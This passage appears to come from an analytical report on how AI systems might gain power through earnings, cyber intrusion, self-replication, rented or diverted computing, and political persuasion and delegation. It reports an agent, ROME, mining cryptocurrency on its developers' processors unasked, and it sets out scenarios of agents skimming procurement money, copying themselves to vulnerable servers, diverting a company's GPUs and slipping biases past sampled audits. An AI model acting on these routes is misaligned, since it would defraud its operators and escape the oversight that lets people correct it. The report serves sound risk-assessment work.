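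However, the simulation supplies the customers, and finding them is often the hardest part of running a real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own business ideas and try to make as much profit as they can in the real world. One company, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Another, Rescheck Desk, had made four sales and lost $134, and several had sold nothing.

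SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, reports the overall results of a test in which AI models ran 15 businesses that started with $1,000 each. After 77 hours, none had made a profit. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, by spending nothing on advertising, but it also made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to bring in revenue, $698 in total, but it lost an average of $203 per business.

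Three days is a very short time to judge a company, and many human founders would also be losing money at that point. But the results count against the idea that a very capable model can quickly find profitable gaps that everyone else has missed. The ideas were sensible enough. Families need funeral programmes at short notice, but they also have to hear about the new company, and existing printers already pay for the advertisements those families see.

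### Selling labour

An AI agent could earn money by freelancing, which requires little starting money and no business idea. The Remote Labor Index (2025), built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how much freelance work AI agents can do. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid people to complete, including architectural drawings, video animation and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and would have earned about $1,700 of the roughly $144,000 that clients had paid.

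Those agents are now more than a year old, and software tasks they couldn't do have become routine, so today's agents would probably do better. Where their work still isn't good enough for a client, someone has to be paid to check and finish it.

Even an agent that does good enough work may earn little from it. Suppose a person charges £200 to prepare a small company's accounts, and an agent can do the job for £2 in computing costs. If only one firm had such an agent, it could charge £150 and make £148 on each set of accounts. Once ten firms rent the same model, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to £2. Customers then save almost £198 each, and the firms make very little. As in Tullock's contest, a lower cost is worth a great deal when only one competitor has it and almost nothing when they all do. The company that develops the model may do better, because it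 can raise the rent as long as no rival offers a model that is nearly as good.

### Who keeps the money?

All these earnings go to somebody other than the agent. In the AI Impacts review, Katja Grace argues that this would put AI systems at a severe disadvantage to people in any gradual competition for power. She says an AI system that is somewhat better than people at intellectual work would probably sell what it produces rather than keep it for its own use, for the same reason that a household doesn't build its own car. But if the pay goes to the owner, the system is no richer after years of excellent work.

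The trading tests show how owners can keep control. In Prediction Arena, the models could buy and sell contracts but could not borrow, move money to another account or use tools the organizers had not approved. In the memecoin test, users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. Since the median account lost about half its value, much of what most users lost probably went to the minority who won, and the agents kept none of it.

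Owners could let an AI agent keep some of what it earns, but the agent currently couldn't legally own it. American law treats an AI system as software, which people and companies own. A system can't hold title to a house or sue a customer who doesn't pay. In 2024, Utah passed a law that forbids any government body in the state to grant or recognize legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would go further by stating that AI systems cannot own property and barring them from serving as company directors or managers.

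The Ohio bill mentions managers because a company is itself a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to exploit this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and later work. An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American company whose owners, called members, can largely choose how to run it through a private agreement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, writes an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, gives the company some money, and then withdraws. The company still exists and owns the money, but it has no human members, and the program makes its decisions.

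Under the model law that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves if it has no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern argues that the founder's agreement can override this rule. In another version, two companies own each other. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes, and a court might well refuse to accept a company that nobody owns. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), warned that criminals would find such companies useful. He doubted that states would prevent them, because states compete for the fees that companies pay to register.

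Utah's law wouldn't clearly stop this arrangement, since the company would be the legal person and the program would only be giving it instructions. Banks are a more practical obstacle, because when a company opens an account, American banks generally have to identify at least one human who has significant control over it. The program could pay somebody to fill that role, but that person could then empty the account. Judged by who could redirect the money in a disagreement, the program would have much less power than its founder intended. It would have more if an owner stayed on as a member, trusted it completely and never checked the accounts.

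### Money without a bank

Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and the network doesn't check whether a person or a program is using the key. An AI agent can therefore control money without legally owning it.

The agent has sole control only if nobody else can obtain the key. That is difficult when the agent runs on someone else's computer, because whoever operates the machine can usually read its memory or switch it off. To spend the money, the agent must also either find sellers who accept cryptocurrency or use an exchange, and most large exchanges ask for identification.

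The best-known AI said to own a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted jokes and strange theories on social media. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and admirers sent it a new token that it had promoted. By October its wallet was worth more than a million dollars, and news reports called the bot a millionaire. But its developer, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so the case is better evidence that an AI system can attract money than that it can keep it. The bot's success also depended on novelty, and thousands of later bots have had to compete for the same admirers.

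### Earning, diverting and accumulating

The evidence is strongest on what AI can earn for other people. General-purpose models have not reliably beaten financial markets, and so far they have lost money when starting their own businesses. They can do a growing amount of paid work, but customers get much of the value because of competition. A better model could change these results quickly, especially in freelance work, where the main obstacle is quality. That would make some owners richer but would not give the agents more money to spend.

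The amount an agent could divert depends mostly on how much money it handles and how closely anyone checks its spending. An agent that buys £2 million of supplies a year could cost its employer £10,000 a year by overpaying a favoured supplier by 0.5%, and an audit might easily miss it. The agent would gain from this only if the supplier did something for it in return.

An AI agent that stole from its employer would be roughly comparable to a dishonest employee. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that the median case of workplace fraud cost $145,000 and lasted a year before anyone discovered it. An agent could be more patient than a human thief and would have no expensive habits that might raise suspicion. However, its employer can record everything it does and replace it immediately. One agent, ROME, used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency without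 anyone asking it to. No study has measured how much an agent in an ordinary company could take before somebody noticed.

There is almost no evidence on how much an agent could accumulate. To build wealth, it would have to get money, keep it out of its owner's reach and earn more than it spent on computing, and tests rarely examine more than one of these steps. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses lost money in their first 77 hours at a rate that would use up each one's $1,000 in about 16 days. Some of that loss may have been start-up costs, so the results of a longer test could be better. An agent that could reliably cover its own costs could keep looking for an opportunity for as long as nobody switched it off.

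## How open are computer networks and computing power?

A trader competes with thousands of firms that watch the same prices, but someone looking for flaws in software has far fewer rivals and much more to search. A flaw here is a programming mistake that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend, such as read private files or take control of a machine. The core of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, has about 40 million lines of code, and a company's network runs hundreds of other programs. Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to take an expert weeks or months. There were never many such experts, and they spent their time on the programs that mattered most to their employers.

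The flaws that people had no time to look for are overlooked opportunities, like small companies whose accounts analysts had no time to read. AI agents now make this kind of search easy, so a newcomer might gain more in computer networks than in financial markets if it finds the flaws first.

### The price of a search

Even software that experts have examined for decades can contain serious mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. By the autumn, software makers were fixing flaws in bulk. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Many of these were probably minor, because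 the kernel's developers count almost any bug that might affect security. Horne thinks the danger comes less from new kinds of attack than from old weaknesses that people have tolerated for too long.

*The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, describes a test in which seven AI models looked for one critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages. An older model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It also knew that the flaw was there, and anyone searching without that knowledge would have to pay for all the searches that found nothing.

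Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models looked for new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, "elite".

### Does the search pay?

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, estimated the monetary value of the flaws that AI agents find in smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to rules in their code. Anyone can read the code, and a flaw may let a stranger take the money. The researchers ran every attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody lost money.

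In October 2025, two models searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5, the cheaper model, on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which would have left a profit of $218.

This is roughly what we would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since flaws worth much more than they cost to find tend to attract thieves. But with only two flaws, the close match could be a coincidence. Other people were certainly looking for flaws too. Four days after the models found one of them, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. In the other case, an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners.

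Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful attack fell by 70%. If the search had cost 70% less, the profit would have risen to about $1,300 per flaw. But rivals can read the same code, and their costs would have fallen too.

A few flaws are worth far more than the rest. When Xiao and colleagues tested models on contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, the simulated thefts took up to $4.6 million, and two contracts accounted for 92% of that. The amount taken from a contract depended mainly on how much money it held. An agent that searched widely would therefore usually find little, but would have a small chance of finding a very large sum. The $4.6 million isn't an estimate of profit, because the researchers had chosen contracts they knew to be vulnerable.

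### A network with nobody watching

Breaking into a company's network usually takes more than one flaw. An intruder has to link many steps together and recover when one fails. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether AI models can do this. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the security firm SpecterOps. In earlier tests, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find, but this time it did not.

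The models had no human help. The table gives the results, with the times and costs that the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

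GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of whether it can get in. AISI plans to test the two separately.

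For an agent seeking power, it matters more that Zero Energy had no staff to notice an intruder and throw it out, only automatic security controls. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in June that agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at other tasks. An intruder in a well-defended network would need all three. However, the finding predates both Astra models and may be out of date, since AI systems can improve a lot in half a year.

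In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network with a planted attack route. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding every time on Zero Energy, a much harder network that AISI had expected to last much longer as a test.

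### When the defenders have the same tools

Software owners can run the same searches for flaws as attackers and fix what they find, even before they release a program. Each patch removes an opportunity for every attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

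Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nonetheless expected attackers to benefit more. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A hospital can't simply let an AI agent rewrite its systems overnight, because a mistake might close its wards. Unlike an attacker, it needs approval, testing and a time when doctors can do without their computers.

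Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap models and widely available software to exploit weaknesses that were already known. A patch protects only those who install it, so a well-known flaw can stay open for years in organizations that find it too costly to fix, and criminals are already competing to exploit such flaws.

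An intruder who enters a company's systems may still be far from its most valuable assets, as a break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 illustrates. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached its source code, customers' conversations or the weights of its models, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws, but Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

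The two accounts don't show whether the agents could have gone further. But salary records would be of little use to an AI system that wanted to run copies of itself elsewhere, because it would need its own weights to do that.

### Could an agent keep going by itself?

Stolen access usually doesn't last. A password works until its owner changes it, and an intruder can use a machine until somebody locks them out. To turn access into lasting power, an AI system would have to keep running somewhere its developers couldn't switch it off.

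METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered whether AI agents could copy themselves, make money, buy computing power with it and evade attempts to shut them down. It found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale. One possible source of income was fraud in which criminals pose as business contacts by email and redirect payments. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

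The estimate measures the market's size, but an agent would have to win its 5% from experienced fraudsters who can also use AI. In Tullock's contest, 20 equally matched competitors each win a twentieth of the prize on average and spend 95% of those winnings competing. An agent that took $200 million on these terms would keep about $10 million. It would do much better if its costs were far below its rivals', and worse if banks learned to recognize its methods.

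AISI's RepliBench (2025) separately tested the skills a model would need to copy itself: obtaining resources, copying its weights, installing them on new machines, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that the success rate on a simplified set of self-copying tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no model try to copy itself without prompting.

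In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which they told models to break into a server and install a working copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The Claude models could not access their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a smaller model that anyone can download. Qwen could also copy itself. In one trial, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

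These servers were easy targets. Each had a simple flaw, no defences, and the powerful graphics processors that a language model needs. The researchers gave the model the server's address, but the model had to find the flaw itself.

Whether copies would spread on the real internet depends on the same arithmetic as an epidemic. If each copy makes r new ones a day and survives for d days, their number grows as long as

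r × d > 1

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that survived for ten days would need to make only one new copy in that time to replace itself. In the experiments, making a copy took between 30 minutes and an hour. If every copy made another each hour and never ran out of targets, one copy would become almost 17 million in a day.

The copies would run out of targets long before that. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and only some of those are vulnerable. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle. As copies used up the easy targets and owners patched the rest, r would fall. Better detection would reduce d. But smaller models are becoming more capable, so the number of machines that could run a useful copy is growing.

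### Paying for computing

An agent could also rent computing power. An A100, one of the processors that Qwen used, costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that fund themselves, mentions an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would barely cover the rent for one A100 at the lower price. This is a single case, and an agent that tried the same thing today would be competing with many others.

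Paying for servers is easy to automate. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that pay for rented servers and copy themselves onto them without human help. The researchers tested the agents on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. A real agent would still need customers who kept paying and hosting companies that didn't close its account. Even then, the hosting company could switch the machine off.

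With $10 million a year, an agent could rent roughly 600 to 1,100 A100s full time. That would be enough to run many copies of a small model, which could do a lot of damage, but not enough to keep up with the leading AI companies. An A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second at best, and might average 40% of that in training. If training a new model takes 10²⁶ calculations, a thousand A100s would need more than 25 years at that rate.

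Stolen processors would train a model even more slowly if they were in different places. Processors constantly exchange results during training, and over ordinary internet connections they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Companies solve this by putting tens of thousands of them in one building, with special cables, cooling and as much electricity as a small town uses. A thief couldn't move such a building, and its owner would soon notice if a large part of it stopped doing paid work. An agent that escaped with a small model would therefore compete against better models with far more computing power.

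An agent already working inside an AI company would avoid many of these problems. It wouldn't have to steal the weights or find a server that could run them. If it could divert 1% of 100,000 processors, it would have a thousand modern ones with fast connections, and the company would pay for the electricity. It would keep them until somebody checked what the processors were running, as Alibaba's engineers did after their firewall flagged ROME's mining.

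## How much political influence could an AI gain?

Unlike using a stolen password, gaining political influence usually requires other people's agreement. Voters have to believe an argument, a minister has to accept advice, or a parliament has to create a post. An AI system might win that agreement honestly or by deception, but either way it would be competing with parties, lobbyists and newspapers that are already trying to win the same people's trust.

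It could try to do so by four routes.

| Route | Who already competes there | What an AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the public | Parties, media, campaign groups, foreign governments | Long, detailed conversations with any number of people at once |
| Advising people who decide | Civil servants, lobbyists, consultants, party aides | Instant, private and nearly free advice on any subject |
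| Receiving delegated authority | The officials, officers and managers who make the decisions now | Faster and cheaper decisions |
| Holding office | Candidates, parties, serving ministers | A promise to be always available and impossible to bribe |

### Persuading the public

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change the political views of adults in the UK, using about 77,000 responses. In each text conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised people's agreement with the position by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

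The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts. Telling them to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. Extra training in persuasion made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so a party that couldn't afford the best model could still compete.

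Across the whole study, only 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

Two months before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530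 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Neither study shows whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results for political opinions in percentage points.

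| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. People were also very bad at noticing which persuaders made inaccurate claims.

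The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of these effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new choice.

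### When both sides have a chatbot

In these experiments, people heard from only one persuader, whereas in a campaign the parties compete to persuade voters. Suppose 1,000 opposing voters finish a conversation with a party's chatbot and one in 20 changes sides. The party gains 50 votes and its rival loses 50, so the party's margin improves by 100. If the rival's chatbot reaches as many people and is just as persuasive, it wins over 50 voters in return and the margin goes back to where it started. Both parties have then paid for a chatbot without gaining an advantage, like the equally matched bidders in Tullock's contest.

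The first party would gain more if it started early, but its gains would have more time to fade. If those gains faded as quickly as opinions did in the 2026 experiments, only about seven of the 50 converts would remain after ten months.

Finding 1,000 voters willing to talk to a chatbot may be harder than persuading them. The people in the experiments had signed up for paid research, and in the 2026 study a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will spend that long discussing tax policy with a party's chatbot. Doubling the number of people who finish a conversation helps a campaign as much as doubling its chatbot's success rate. Established parties can already attract people through mailing lists, volunteers and famous candidates.

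A general-purpose chatbot wouldn't have to find an audience, because hundreds of millions of people already use such chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. It might move opinion by leaning slightly towards one side in its ordinary answers, and repeated conversations could renew the effect as it fades. But outsiders can ask it and rival chatbots the same questions and compare the answers, so a strong lean would be easy to discover.

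Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest use AI, the companies that supply it may gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model could do something similar without its developer's knowledge. If two parties rented the same model, it could make a slightly weaker case for one of them. That party might never find out, since it would have trouble telling a weak argument from an unpopular policy.

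### What propagandists have achieved

Covert propaganda campaigns give some idea of how effective AI-assisted persuasion is outside experiments. In May 2024, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that AI could help propagandists write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem of getting their material to people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

Two later campaigns found better ways to reach people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes how Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the Russian group released a fake recording during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee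 of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered their articles to real publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles, including one outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

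OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and most score 1 or 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. These scores reflect how far a campaign's claims spread and who responded to them, but they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that stories in established media reached more people than posts from fake accounts. Both campaigns were therefore most successful when they reached audiences that other outlets already had. OpenAI thought the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

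An AI system trying to gain influence for itself could copy these methods, but it would face the same editors, fact-checkers and investigators as the human operators. It would also depend on an AI company not noticing its activity, unless the system ran on computers it controlled.

### Advising the people who decide

An adviser needs to convince only a few people, and they have asked for advice. Ministers and generals have long had more advisers than they can listen to, so an AI would face competition here too. But an AI assistant can be available when other advisers are not, such as when an official drafts a memo late at night.

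An AI can change what people think even when it only helps them with wording. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions moved towards it in a survey afterwards.

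Officials don't always defer to an algorithm. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But they may have been more careful because the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused many parents of benefit fraud.

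Experience seems to matter in security decisions as well. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew slightly more relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more still. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might behave differently.

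The clearest warning from business is an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications with the help of AI systems of different quality (Dell'Acqua, 2022, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*). Recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort on each application and judged applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. They had good reason to trust the better system, but did so even when it was wrong.

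In war, people may have very little time to check an AI's recommendations. In 2024, the Israeli publication +972 Magazine reported that intelligence officers had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army disputed this account. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

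### How advice turns into authority

An AI system can gain authority over decisions without defeating any rival, because checking its work takes time. Suppose a benefits official handles 200 claims a week and an AI system recommends an answer to each. Checking a recommendation properly takes ten minutes, so checking all of them takes 33 hours. If the system makes one mistake in 200, the official spends those hours finding a single error. The office will probably decide to check only a few claims, and the system will then decide most of them, even though nobody proposed giving it that power and no rival tried to stop it.

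The official can still overrule the system, so it keeps its influence only if it gives her no reason to. Suppose she checks ten random claims a week and the system starts wrongly favouring certain applicants. If it does this in one claim out of 20, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one case within four weeks. If it does so in one out of 200, her chance is only 18%, and a single case would look like an ordinary mistake. Occasional checks can prevent large abuses but may miss small ones for a long time. A small bias brings little power in one office, but it could bring more if the same system works in thousands of offices.

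The law limits some of this influence. Since 2017, German law has allowed a fully automatic administrative decision only if another law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. A rule like this can require an official to sign all other decisions, but it can't ensure that she reads the files before signing.

Competition makes it harder for an AI system to win an election or a government contract, but rivalry between people can also speed up delegation by giving them a reason to hand over decisions they would have preferred to keep. If one army lets machines choose targets and reacts within seconds, its opponent may feel it can't wait for a human officer to decide. A company whose managers approve every price may lose customers to one that lets software set prices.

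### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

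Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither man named Anthropic.

Responding to an Axios report, Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He opposes AI that governs society but often supports AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report.

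The companies disagree less than these exchanges suggest, since all of them say that people should remain in control and all of them sell systems that take over more work. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but harder to apply to the benefits office. Deciding one claim is a task, but an AI system that decides every claim in the country determines who gets public money, which is a large part of what a government does. It could reach that position one task at a time, without anybody agreeing that it should govern.

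### Holding office

The most famous AI office-holder has no independent legal power. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's website, as a minister that would make public contracts free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Any authority Diella exercised was legally his, and he could take it back.

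AI systems have also run for election, though the law requires a human to stand on their behalf. *Synthetic political actors* (Malý, Sandri and Barberà, 2026) examines ten AI candidates and parties in eight countries. Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of an American city in 2024, promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He won 327 votes and came fourth of six. AI Steve, a digital version of a British businessman, won 179 votes and came last of eight. Denmark's Synthetic Party, led by a chatbot called Leader Lars, didn't collect enough signatures to get on the ballot.

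Japan's Team Mirai did much better. It grew out of Takahiro Anno's 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo, which used AI to collect voters' concerns and answer their questions. In 2026, the party won 11 seats in the lower house of parliament with 3.8 million votes. But the AI mainly helped a human politician reach more voters, and the party's human members of parliament could ignore the software if they disagreed with it. A proxy like Miller could also ignore it, because a promise to obey a chatbot would be very hard to enforce.

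An AI system therefore can't win elected office unless the law changes, and changing the law would require support from politicians who answer to a suspicious public. Castro reports that in a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that such centres would raise electricity prices. The survey results concern data centres rather than AI officials, but politicians have noticed the public's hostility. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". This hostility makes it risky for a politician to give an AI system a title. It does much less to stop an official from accepting the system's recommendations, because voters rarely see that happen.

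### What people choose to grant

In the AI Impacts review, Katja Grace argues that a person's power depends largely on what society allows them to do, including whether they have a job, whether people listen to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. The same would be true of an AI system that gained its power by dealing with people, and people could refuse to grant it much. They would have reason to refuse even if the system was completely trustworthy, because they couldn't be sure that it was. An employer, for example, might reasonably prefer a slightly worse arrangement with a person in charge.

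Grace allows for an exception, since a sufficiently persuasive system might convince people to give it power they would otherwise have withheld. The experiments on persuasion make this more plausible, though they tested single conversations with strangers, whose opinions mostly drifted back. A minister who consults the same assistant every day gives it many chances to repeat an argument, perhaps with no rival adviser present to answer it. The system also wouldn't have to convince the public, since one prime minister's decision was enough to give Diella its title.

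## Could an AI create new sources of power?

An AI system seeking money, votes or passwords has to get them from people who want to keep them. If this competition leaves it little to gain, its main alternative is to invent a new source of power that incumbents don't already hold. In 1940, for example, radar let Britain detect approaching German bombers, which was worth more to it than a few hundred extra aircraft.

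### From a discovery to domination

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He thought this depended largely on how long the final stage of development took. If it took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish it before any rival had begun. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he concluded that the first superintelligence "may shape the future of Earth-originating life".

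To dominate others through a discovery, an inventor has to keep the discovery secret or move too fast for secrecy to matter. The inventor usually also has to build something, then use it before others copy it, find a defence or intervene.

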